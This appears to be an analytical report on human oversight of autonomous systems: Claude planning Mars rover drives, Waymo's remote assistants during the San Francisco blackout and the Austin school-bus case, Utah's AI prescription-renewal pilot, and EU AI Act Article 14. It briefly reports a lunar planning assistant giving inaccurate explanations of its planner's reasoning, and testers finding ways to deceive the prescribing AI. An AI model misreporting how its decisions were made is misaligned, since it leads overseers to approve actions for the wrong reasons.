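JPL's engineers expect Claude to halve the time needed to plan a route, according to Anthropic, which doesn't give the number of hours or say whether the estimate includes preparing Claude's data and reviewing its plans. Anthropic also expects the saving to let operators fit in more drives, but planning time is only one constraint. JPL quotes Mark Maimone, a deputy team chief for the rover, as saying that camera glare forces it to park by mid-afternoon when it is driving towards the Sun.

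Vandi Verma, a roboticist at JPL, hopes that generative AI and other tools will help rovers handle drives of a kilometre or more. Such drives also depend on locating the rover accurately, because its estimated position becomes less certain the further it drives. JPL has been developing a separate system that compares the rover's photographs with a map made from orbital images. The rover first located itself this way on 2 February 2026, after a 159-metre drive.

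The December drives appear to be the only ones a language model has planned so far. In October 2026, JPL still described the rover's waypoints as "selected by rover planners on Earth".

### Why two drives cannot give a failure rate

Two successes in two attempts are compatible with almost any failure rate. The last column of the table shows how many consecutive successes would be needed to rule out each listed failure rate with 95% confidence, if every drive has the same, independent chance of failing.

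| True failure rate | Chance that both drives succeed | Successes needed to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 5 |
| 20% | 64% | 14 |
| 5% | 90% | 59 |
| 1% | 98% | 299 |

Real drives would need even more attempts, because failures on Mars cluster in particular places. Perseverance tracks its movement by following features in its photographs. Maimone and colleagues report that this method had failed about 80 times by December 2025, with 34 of those failures on one 75-metre stretch of bland ground. Claude's two drives were two days apart on the same crater rim, so they provide little evidence of how its plans would work on different terrain.

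A completed drive shows only that no serious error got past all the checks, so counting reviewers' corrections would be a better way to measure how often Claude's drafts contain serious errors. JPL could have Claude and human planners each plan the same 100 routes, then ask reviewers to correct the plans without knowing who made them. Most of this would need only the simulator.

### Conditions that are scarce elsewhere

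JPL could check these plans thoroughly because the rover drives a few hundred metres a day at most, and engineers can study the whole route before it sets off. People can't check every step in advance when a cooling system changes its settings every few minutes, or when a coding agent's next command depends on the result of the last one.

Faithful simulators are also rare. Many software companies have a staging environment, but it seldom reproduces their customers' behaviour or every outside service. JPL has a full-scale test rover on Earth in addition to its digital twin, but the test rover was not always available. When new driving software was ready in 2024 and 2025, engineers had removed some of the test rover's wheel motors for other tests. JPL sent the software to Mars anyway but kept the new driving features switched off until it could test them, according to Maimone and colleagues.

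Expert reviewers may become scarcer at JPL. The robotic operations team, which has had up to 60 engineers, lost 25 people between September 2024 and December 2025 through layoffs, budget cuts and ordinary departures. JPL replaced only 40% of them. Faster planning would help a smaller team keep the rover moving. But if the team uses the time saved to plan more drives, each plan could get less scrutiny, as pull requests did at the software company that doubled its output.

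Language models might also make plans easier to review. In the lunar study by Ho and colleagues, a conventional search program plans the route, and a language model answers scientists' questions about it or reruns the planner with different conditions. Scientists currently check such plans by hand. An AI judge found 90.9% of the assistant's answers faithful to the planner's output, compared with 26.7% for the same model without tools or documents. The judge agreed with human reviewers 87.8% of the time, so the figure is approximate.

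The assistant reliably looked up facts and ran new plans, but gave inconsistent answers about how the planner worked and why it had chosen a path. It sometimes wrongly said that the planner treated uncertainty about the ice only as a tiebreaker. A scientist who relied on that explanation could approve a route for the wrong reason, even though the assistant had no power to change the route.

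## Driverless cars and their remote assistants

Unlike a parked Mars rover, a driverless taxi that stops at a junction can block buses and ambulances, so it needs help quickly. Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that leads the American robotaxi market, employs remote assistants to provide that help. The car's onboard system detects its surroundings, plans its path and controls the steering and brakes. The assistants don't normally drive, and they become involved only when the system sends a request.

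### Who drives and who answers

In a letter to Senator Edward Markey dated 17 February 2026, Waymo's head of operations, Ryan McNamara, describes how the company's cars request help from remote assistants. If a parked truck blocks the lane, for example, the onboard system sends a request, and software assigns it to a free assistant who has passed a test for that kind of task. The assistant suggests a path around the truck, and the onboard system decides whether to take it. McNamara cites a case in which a car waited to follow a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. After handling a request, the assistant returns to a pool and takes the next one, which may come from any car.

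A remote assistant's answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average. The onboard system stays in control while it waits, and McNamara writes that it resolves the vast majority of its questions before anyone replies. It also sends requests when it could proceed confidently without help. Some requests have little to do with driving, such as those to check whether a passenger has left the cabin clean.

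Waymo's arrangement is a form of escalation, which differs from the two other ways a person can support a driverless car.

| Arrangement | What the person does | Effect of a slow connection |
|---|---|---|
| Remote assistance | Answers a question or suggests a path | The car may wait longer |
| Remote driving | Steers and controls the speed from elsewhere | Steering and braking come too late |
| Safety driver in the car | Watches the road and can intervene | None |

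Waymo has one tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car stops in a traffic lane on a fast road, a specialist on Waymo's Event Response Team can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph. In February, McNamara wrote that nobody had used this tool outside training. The team also handles collisions, police and towing.

### One assistant for 43 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) confirms the figures the company gave the Senate. In February, about 70 assistants, including the Event Response Team, were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one assistant for every 43 cars. The total workforce must be several times larger, because filling 70 posts around the clock takes 11,760 hours a week, or about 290 people working 40 hours each.

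Waymo doesn't ask its remote assistants to watch its cars in turn. An assistant who did so with 43 cars could give each one only 84 seconds an hour, which would be useless for preventing a collision. Time per trip is a better measure of how much help is available. Waymo's cars made over 400,000 trips a week, so even if the assistants had never been idle, they could have spent no more than about 106 seconds on the average trip. Nearly all the driving therefore happens without human attention.

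*Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the fleet had grown to about 4,000 cars by October and that Waymo plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. A recall in November covered 4,488 cars. If 70 assistants were still on duty, each would serve 64 cars. Keeping February's ratio with 20,000 cars would take about 470 assistants. Waymo expects to need fewer because its cars have been requesting help less often per mile.

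About half of the assistants work in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half in two cities in the Philippines. A signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and the American centres, and 250 milliseconds between a car and the Philippine ones. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report on seven companies, treats the longer delay as a safety risk. It could be one for remote driving, since the report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can be dangerous. But the time a person needs to understand the scene matters much more in remote assistance. A car going 35 mph travels 1.6 metres in the extra 100 milliseconds, and 78 metres in the five seconds someone might take to answer.

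Another objection in the report is that Waymo's staff in the Philippines hold Philippine driving licences, not American ones. Waymo replies that it trains them in local road rules and leaves the most complex emergencies to staff in the United States.

Waymo and the other six companies won't publish how often their cars request help. Without that number, the ratio of assistants to cars can't show how busy the assistants are. The same ratio could mean that the cars rarely need help or that they often have to wait for it.

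### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But they sometimes asked an assistant to confirm that it was safe to go, a precaution from the company's early days. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the power cut caused a spike in these requests and a backlog.

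The cars coped fairly well at first. As the outage continued into the evening, they sent more and more requests, and some stood at junctions waiting for an answer, a Waymo director told a city hearing in March. Waymo's data show 1,593 stoppages in the affected area, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Just over 800 cars entered the area between noon and 11 pm, an average of about two stoppages each. City officials said the count covered stops of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

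In its first account of the day, Waymo said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals but did not say how many times they had stalled. Together, the figures suggest about one long stop for every four or five crossings. The comparison is rough because some cars may have been stuck in ordinary traffic and the two counts may cover different hours.

Mobile network failures may also have contributed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic signals. In its account, Waymo blames the number of requests and doesn't mention lost connections.

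Stalled Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. The city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one employee spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor eventually asked Waymo's chief executive to take the cars off the streets, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

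Waymo then suspended the service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to depots in waves. It had waited because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and because the electricity company had estimated that power would return sooner than it did.

Waymo can now tell its whole fleet about a regional power cut, so that cars at junctions where the traffic lights are out "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", as a company director put it at the hearing. It has also trained more hotline staff and set up a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

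This should prevent the same backlog, but it does so by removing a human check. The check's value depends on how often an assistant told a car to wait when it would otherwise have gone, and Waymo hasn't published that figure. If assistants almost always confirmed the car's own choice, the requests mainly caused delay.

### Why the help ran out

Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the breakdown an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, according to Fortune (2025). A simplified example shows how a staff more than adequate on most days can be overwhelmed.

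Suppose 800 cars share 20 assistants, close to Waymo's ratio. Each answer takes 30 seconds, and a car stands still until it gets one. On an ordinary day, each car asks for help once per hour of driving, for reasons unrelated to the other cars. About seven assistants are then busy at any moment. The chance that more than 20 cars need help at once is less than one in 100,000, so the company might reasonably think it has too many assistants.

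In a power cut, all the cars meet dark traffic lights. Suppose each one now sends a request after every five minutes of driving.

| Situation | Assistants needed | Assistants on duty | Length of each stop | Cars stopped at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 7 | 20 | 30 seconds | 7 |
| Power cut | 73 | 20 | 15 minutes | 600 |
| Power cut, twice the staff | 73 | 40 | 5 minutes | 400 |
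| Power cut, a tenth as many requests | 8 | 20 | 30 seconds | 8 |

Twenty assistants can answer 40 requests a minute, so each of the 800 cars gets an answer once every 20 minutes. Each car drives for five of those minutes and stands still for the other 15. Doubling the staff would still leave half of the cars stopped, but reducing the number of requests would solve the problem.

The same power cut doesn't create this shortage for ordinary cars, because each has its own driver. Sharing one assistant among dozens of cars saves labour only while the cars need help at different times. The example ignores that a real company can reassign assistants from other cities to a local emergency. But stalled cars also create new requests by blocking each other. Writing for Stanford CIS, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that clearing them might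 require moving particular cars first. Assistants who handle each car's request separately may find it difficult to move the cars in the right order.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, says it monitors how busy its assistants are and can take cars out of service before help runs short. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, writes that if nobody answers one of Aurora's driverless trucks, the truck should carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's cars can also pull over if they lose contact with the assistants. But on 20 December many waited at junctions, so a slow answer apparently didn't trigger the same response as a lost connection.

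Waymo's message covers power cuts, but other events can also affect many cars at once. Over the Fourth of July holiday in 2026, some of its cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). In November, Waymo paused its service in the city after several cars could not get through flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). A shortage of assistants may not have caused either problem, but both show that cars of the same design can fail together. Koopman says regulators would be "derelict" if they did not require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake, which could damage roads, power and mobile networks at once (Insurance Journal, 2025, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*).

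### A wrong answer about a school bus

A remote assistant can answer promptly and still be wrong. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that was picking up children. The bus was flashing its red lights and had extended its stop arms, so traffic in both directions had to stop. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

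This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents. The board has not yet determined the probable cause. There was no crash. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the Waymo car moved off.

The car had behaved correctly until the assistant intervened. Markey's report cites the case as evidence against the companies' assurances that their cars ignore dangerous advice. Those assurances are more plausible when an assistant suggests a path, because the onboard system can check whether the path is clear. The answer to a factual question is much harder to check, because the system's own uncertainty prompted the question. Requiring the car to stay stopped unless two assistants agreed would have caused little delay,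 and the car was empty.

Other questions in the report are whether the assistant had an American licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. The assistant was in Novi, Michigan, so Waymo's use of overseas staff did not cause this error. The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't include what the assistant could see or why they answered "No".

Waymo had already announced a recall in December 2025 to update the software of 3,067 cars, after Austin's school district reported several cases of its cars passing stopped school buses. Nobody outside the company knows how many of its remote assistants' answers are wrong. Waymo measures their accuracy and speed, and it suspends assistants who make mistakes until they have retrained. It also paid for an outside audit in 2025, which confirmed that its practices met an industry standard. McNamara's letter includes no error rate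 from the audit or from Waymo's own checks.

Escalation can't help when the onboard system doesn't recognise a problem. California banned Waymo from freeways from 11 November 2026, after three of its cars entered a closed construction area and another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo replied that the construction incident caused no injuries or collisions, and it restricted freeway driving elsewhere while it reviewed its performance. It then recalled all 4,488 cars because they could enter closed freeway lanes or fail to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes both problems without mentioning assistants, but if the cars sent no request, more assistants would have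 made no difference.

### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

Waymo told the Senate that in its first 127 million miles without a driver, its cars were in 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. At the San Francisco hearing, the company put the reduction in that city at 88%. Comparing the cars with drivers in the same areas is fairer than using a national average.

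McNamara doesn't explain in the letter how Waymo calculated the human rate. A fair comparison would also match the types of road, times of day and weather. Waymo can suspend its service in a flood while many people still have to drive, which removes some of the most dangerous miles from its record. Serious crashes are also rare, so the percentage may rest on a small number of them. 127 million miles is too few to compare death rates. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, over roughly 3.2 trillion miles of driving. At that rate, 127 million miles would lead to one or two deaths on average, so even a record of no deaths would be weak evidence that Waymo's cars are less deadly than human drivers.

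The figure is also out of date. At four million miles a week, the fleet would have driven another 127 million miles by early autumn, in more cities. The figure covers the whole operation, including the remote assistants, so it doesn't show how safe the cars would be without them.

It also leaves out the incidents in San Francisco and Austin, because nobody crashed when a Waymo car passed the school bus or when others delayed an ambulance. Waymo's cars could be much less likely than human drivers to injure someone in a collision and still create a new kind of risk by stopping in large numbers.

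### What Waymo will not disclose

Markey, a Democrat, wrote to seven companies in February 2026, and both he and the Republican congressman Buddy Carter have raised concerns about remote staff, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). No federal standards cover remote assistance. After publishing his report in March, Markey asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

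California officials have also had trouble getting answers from Waymo. In January, the company would not tell the state's utilities commission how many cars had stalled in the power cut, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo called the number a trade secret and that a judge reprimanded the company for withholding it. Waymo later gave the number as 1,593. At the March hearing, it declined to say how long the cars had obstructed traffic, when it would expand its capacity to respond, or how many assistants it had for each car, although it had already published the two numbers needed to calculate the overall ratio.

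Waymo argues that data on requests would show competitors how its technology and operations are progressing. It also considers the number of requests a poor measure of the cars' performance, since most need no answer. That is a fair objection to counting every request, but Markey had also asked what proportion led a car to change its driving plan, which would show how much the cars depend on people. Regulators could also require companies to report how long cars wait for an answer during the busiest hour of the year, which would reveal a shortage of assistants that an average of "a matter of seconds" hides. Companies could give regulators both figures confidentially.

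### Tesla's additional supervision

Tesla began a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025. In spring 2026, most of its robotaxis still carried a safety driver in the front passenger seat, according to techyes (2026). Like Waymo, Tesla has remote staff who respond to requests, but Tesla's staff have more control over the cars. They can change a car's path and, as a last resort, drive it. Tesla told Markey that they can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph.

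A safety driver in each car can respond to a blocked road without a mobile connection, and cars don't have to queue for help during a power cut. But a person who has nothing to do for hours may react too slowly in an emergency. Putting a driver in each car also removes most of the labour saving that driverless taxis are supposed to provide. Waymo's fleet of 3,000 would have needed up to 3,000 people on duty instead of 70.

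Remote driving could clear a stranded car without sending someone to collect it. But in a citywide power cut it might worsen the shortage of operators, because each would have to stay with one car for minutes instead of answering a question in seconds. It also needs a fast, reliable connection, which the San Francisco power cut disrupted. Tesla hasn't published how many remote staff it has or how often they drive its cars.

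## AI renewal of prescriptions in Utah

In a programme announced on 6 January 2026, Utah lets an AI system from the telehealth company Doctronic decide whether to renew patients' existing prescriptions. American law normally leaves this decision to licensed professionals. The state plans to reduce doctors' checks in stages. At first, a doctor must approve every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. If the AI does well, doctors will check renewals only afterwards, and eventually only a sample of them.

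The programme was still in its first stage after about seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The results published so far therefore come from a system that needed a doctor's approval to send any prescription.

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the state legislature created in 2024, can suspend particular state rules for a company for a limited time while it collects data. The office signed a contract with Doctronic in October 2025, although the document is titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026). The contract lasts 12 months, and the state can extend it once for up to another 12.

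### From request to pharmacy

Suppose a man takes lisinopril for high blood pressure and has no refills left. On its website, Doctronic first tells him that he is dealing with an AI, how the company will use his data and how to complain to the state. He proves his identity through an outside service and uploads a photo of his pill bottle or its label. Software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name on the label matches his identity. It then searches Surescripts, a national database of pharmacy records, for a newer prescription. If his doctor has since changed the dose, the system passes the case to a doctor licensed in Utah.

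The AI then asks why he takes the drug, whether it is working and whether he has noticed side effects. It also asks about allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any blood tests he was due to have. It compares his answers with clinical guidelines and either approves a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply or escalates the case to a doctor. It can't change the dose or start a new drug.

The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point and must see a clinician, in person or remotely, after a limited number of renewals.

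Much of this depends on what the patient knows and remembers to mention. Pharmacy records list the drugs he has received, but not his test results, his diagnoses or a specialist's note telling him to stop taking a drug. If his kidneys have deteriorated without his noticing, the AI may have no reason to escalate the case. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) acknowledges that such gaps matter most in the treatment of chronic disease, which is what the programme covers.

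### Which drugs the AI can renew

The agreement lists 192 drugs, including statins, antidepressants, asthma inhalers, contraceptives and tablets for diabetes and high blood pressure. It excludes controlled substances and, according to the state's memo, injectable drugs, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

The last exclusion is looser than it sounds. The memo gives metformin, a diabetes drug, as an example of a medicine for which recent kidney tests are relevant, yet metformin is on the list. Blood thinners are also on the list. In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), Alan Smith, who chairs the state's medical licensing board, points out that they can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

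After members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns, the office proposed stricter rules for several drugs.

| Drug | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Flecainide, for irregular heartbeat | Remove it from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent clots | Ask about signs of bleeding before each renewal and send any "yes" to a doctor; limit the first supply to 30 days; require recent blood tests, a doctor's visit at about day 90 and a doctor's review twice a year after that |
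| Prednisone and methylprednisolone, which are steroids | Never renew short courses automatically; for long-term prednisone, require a doctor's visit at day 60 and then every quarter |
| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic | Require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a doctor's visit at day 90 |

These rules require a doctor's involvement at fixed times for the riskier drugs, whether or not the AI detects a problem. But they don't cover every similar drug. The memo doesn't mention ticagrelor, which is on the original list and also prevents clots and can cause bleeding.

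### Three stages of review

| Stage | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every AI decision, before the pharmacy receives the renewal |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every AI decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

The 250 patients are the programme's total across all classes of drug. The list has 192 drugs, so the average is little more than one patient per drug, and most of the patients will probably be taking the most common ones.

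Doctronic, however, told Fierce Healthcare that the second stage was a check of 10% of cases. Doctors would then review about 100 of the 1,000 patients' cases instead of all of them. In April, the state still described the second stage as a doctor's review of each prescription soon after the AI issues it.

The agreement specifies what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no score that the AI must reach to move to the next stage. Under Utah's later agreement with Legion, whose AI renews psychiatric drugs, doctors must agree with more than 98% of the AI's first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000 for it to advance, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. A fixed score makes it harder for an impatient company or state to rush the AI to the next stage, but it can also give reviewers who work for the company a reason to agree with the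 AI.

### What 250 cases without an error would show

Suppose doctors check 250 renewals and find no mistakes. By the same calculation as for the Mars drives, the 95% upper bound on the AI's error rate, *p*, is the rate at which such a run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)²⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/250 = 1.2%

Under the rule of three in statistics, the upper bound on the error rate after *n* cases without an error is about 3/*n*. The true rate could be zero, but 250 cases are too few to rule out a rate of 1.2%, which would mean 1,200 mistaken renewals in every 100,000.

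| Cases without an error | 95% upper bound | Errors this allows in 100,000 renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The rule applies only if the cases are independent and resemble later ones, and if the doctors notice every mistake. If doctors notice only half of the mistakes, the upper bound after 250 cases doubles to 2.4%. Several renewals for one patient aren't independent, because the same forgotten diagnosis could affect all of them. The error rate for a single drug could also be much higher than the overall bound. If only five of the 250 patients take a particular blood thinner, five renewals without a mistake are compatible with an error rate of up to 45% for that drug.

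Reviews of this size are likely to miss rare, severe errors. Suppose one renewal in 10,000 causes serious bleeding, so that 100,000 renewals would harm ten people. The first 250 cases would have a 2.5% chance of including such an error, and the first 1,250 would have a 12% chance. In stage three, a 5% sample would miss all ten harmful renewals about 60% of the time. If the sample did include one, the patient might already have been taking the drug for weeks.

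Complaints are unlikely to reveal the unsafe renewals that doctors don't review. Patients whom the AI refuses have an obvious reason to object, but a patient who gets an unsafe renewal may never connect it with a later illness. Doctronic must report patient harm, but only harm "of which Participant becomes aware". The company also has a language model check every conversation, which could find errors outside the doctors' sample, but the agreement doesn't specify how many it must catch.

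Researchers could learn more about severe errors by giving the AI simulated patients with known dangers, such as a new ulcer, and counting how many it escalates. They could also use hospital records to check whether its patients are admitted for bleeding more often than similar patients whose prescriptions are renewed by doctors.

### Results from the first five months

In May, the state published results as percentages. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but doesn't give the number of cases, so the last column below applies the percentages to a hypothetical 250 requests.

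| Outcome | Published share | In 250 requests |
|---|---|---|
| The AI recommended renewal | 72% | 180 |
| The first doctor agreed | 91% of recommendations | 164 |
| Neither the first nor a second doctor agreed | 3% of recommendations | 5 |
| The AI escalated the case | 28% | 70 |
| The doctor found the escalation too cautious | 31% of escalations | 22 |

When the first doctor didn't agree to a renewal, it was because they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second doctor reviewed these cases and considered most of the renewals appropriate, which raised agreement from 91% to 97%. This second review could raise the AI's score but not lower it, because it left out the cases that the first doctor had approved. The 97% is still below the score that Legion has to reach. If the same pattern continued once the AI acted alone, about 3,000 of every 100,000 renewals would be ones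 that two doctors would have held back for more information.

Most of those 3,000 would probably do no serious harm. Doctronic rated the risk in its early disagreements between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the program. Reviewers also agreed with the AI as often as with each other, according to *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board. That finding is less reassuring because the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors and judged each renewal on the information that the AI had collected. If the AI failed to ask about a recent hospital stay, its recommendation could look sound to both doctors. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

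The AI's caution is a good sign for safety, but it limits the benefit. The office calls this caution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, as quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, and says it is in no hurry to reduce it. Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. Without the escalations that doctors found too cautious, the AI would approve about 81% of requests instead of 72%. However, the doctors' earlier reviews would then be evidence about an older version, and the change might also lead the AI to approve some requests that it had been right to escalate.

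As of the status page, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the state. The office had received customer support enquiries unrelated to safety. It did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it planned to measure most of them in later stages.

### Missed doses and scarce doctors

The state's case for the programme begins with patients who stop taking their medicine. In its memo, the state cites estimates that link missed medication to about 125,000 deaths and $100 billion to $300 billion in avoidable spending a year in the United States. Faster renewals could prevent only some of this harm. Doctronic's other founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, and that figure includes people who can't afford the drug.

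Access to doctors is a stronger argument for AI renewal in Utah. All but five of the state's counties lack enough primary care doctors in at least part of the county, according to Doctronic's proposal, and 22.1% of adults have no primary care provider, according to the memo. New patients can wait weeks or months for an appointment, while the AI can answer in minutes.

These patients would gain the most from the AI, but it may also have the least information about them. The office considered allowing renewals only when Doctronic could obtain the patient's full health record or the patient agreed to a free video appointment. It rejected this requirement because many people who have no regular doctor would be excluded. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept the appointment, and note the reason when they decline.

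The office also compares the AI with current practice. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without a doctor's approval, and doctors in busy clinics often approve requests from a queue with little review. Requiring full records from Doctronic would therefore hold it to a higher standard than some existing services. But the office concedes that the comparison is incomplete, because a pharmacist may know the customer and can talk to them face to face, and an emergency doctor can examine the patient.

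### Objections from doctors and security testers

On 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They had learned of the programme only after it was running. They wrote that a clinician must reassess the dose, side effects and interactions at every refill, and that patients may otherwise stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years.

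The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. The doctor's approval addresses the call for an immediate suspension, but not the board's objection to what happens once doctors stop approving every renewal. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board.

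National medical bodies share the concern. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that patients are at risk whenever clinical decisions lack appropriate oversight by a doctor. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes AI in medicine, replies that the opposition stems mainly from doctors' economic fears. Those fears may explain some of the opposition, but his reply doesn't address the point about blood thinners, which the state took seriously enough to propose new rules.

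Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, accepts AI prescribing in principle but told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch. The study Doctronic submitted supports his criticism. It compared the AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care consultations and found the same leading diagnosis in 81% of them, but it didn't test whether the AI could tell when a long-term drug had become unsuitable. The first stage of the programme is a reasonably safe way to collect that evidence, provided the state waits for it before starting the next stage.

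Outside security testers also found potential weaknesses that someone could exploit by deliberately misusing the system. The state replied that safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that firm blocks prevent the AI from authorising controlled substances. This reply addresses the risk to ordinary patients better than the risk from people who set out to deceive the AI. The damage those people can do is limited because they can't get opioids from it. For now, a doctor might also notice a suspicious request, but in stage two the doctor could notice it only after the pharmacy had received the prescription.

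### Who is liable

The agreement protects Doctronic from state action for letting an AI authorise renewals, as long as the company follows the rules. It gives similar protection to doctors whose names appear on AI renewals but who have no contact with the patient. It doesn't stop an injured patient from suing.

Doctronic's terms of service said that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May the office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for AI renewals, and its slides for the board list changes to the terms among the programme's improvements. Doctronic also says it has malpractice insurance for its AI. In stage three, the doctor named on a prescription may never have looked at it. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford University, explains in Marketplace's *Utah is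 experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not yet decided whether a company is responsible for its AI's prescribing errors as a doctor is for their own.

Utah can't waive federal law. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, told Perrone that it had not authorised any AI chatbot. Doctronic regards its AI as part of medical practice, which states regulate. Its executives wouldn't say whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

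### From renewals to first prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah added three more health pilots and brought in outside evaluators, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026). One pilot, run by Nolla Health, lets an AI issue first prescriptions for acne creams and other treatments applied to the skin. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that a doctor approves prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance, reviews those for the next 500 daily after the AI has issued them, and then checks a weekly sample.

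A hundred cases without an error would leave an upper bound of 3% on the error rate, more than twice the bound from Doctronic's 250 cases. That may be acceptable for Nolla, because its AI can choose only from treatments approved in advance and the pilot excludes severe acne and oral drugs. It would be much harder to justify for the blood thinners on Doctronic's list. Doctronic also hopes to add injectable diabetes drugs once it has shown that the system is safe.

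## Legal duties to keep a person in charge

Utah's agreement with Doctronic sets out when doctors can stop approving one AI system's decisions. Two European Union laws apply much more widely. The AI Act requires companies to design certain AI systems so that people can oversee them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, protects people from some decisions that computers make alone. An AI agent can fall under both laws, one or neither, depending on its purpose and on how much a person contributes to the decision.

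### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act covers only "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes AI for hiring, credit scoring and many medical devices. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
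- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The article allows a system to act without anyone approving each decision, as long as someone can follow what it is doing, overrule it and stop it. The oversight measures must also be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

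Awareness of automation bias is probably the hardest of these to turn into better oversight. Most of the 1,053 testers in Anthropic's experiment approved the dangerous command they were shown, and a course on automation bias might not have changed that. A company could give its staff this course, meet the wording of the article, and still have overseers who approve nearly everything.

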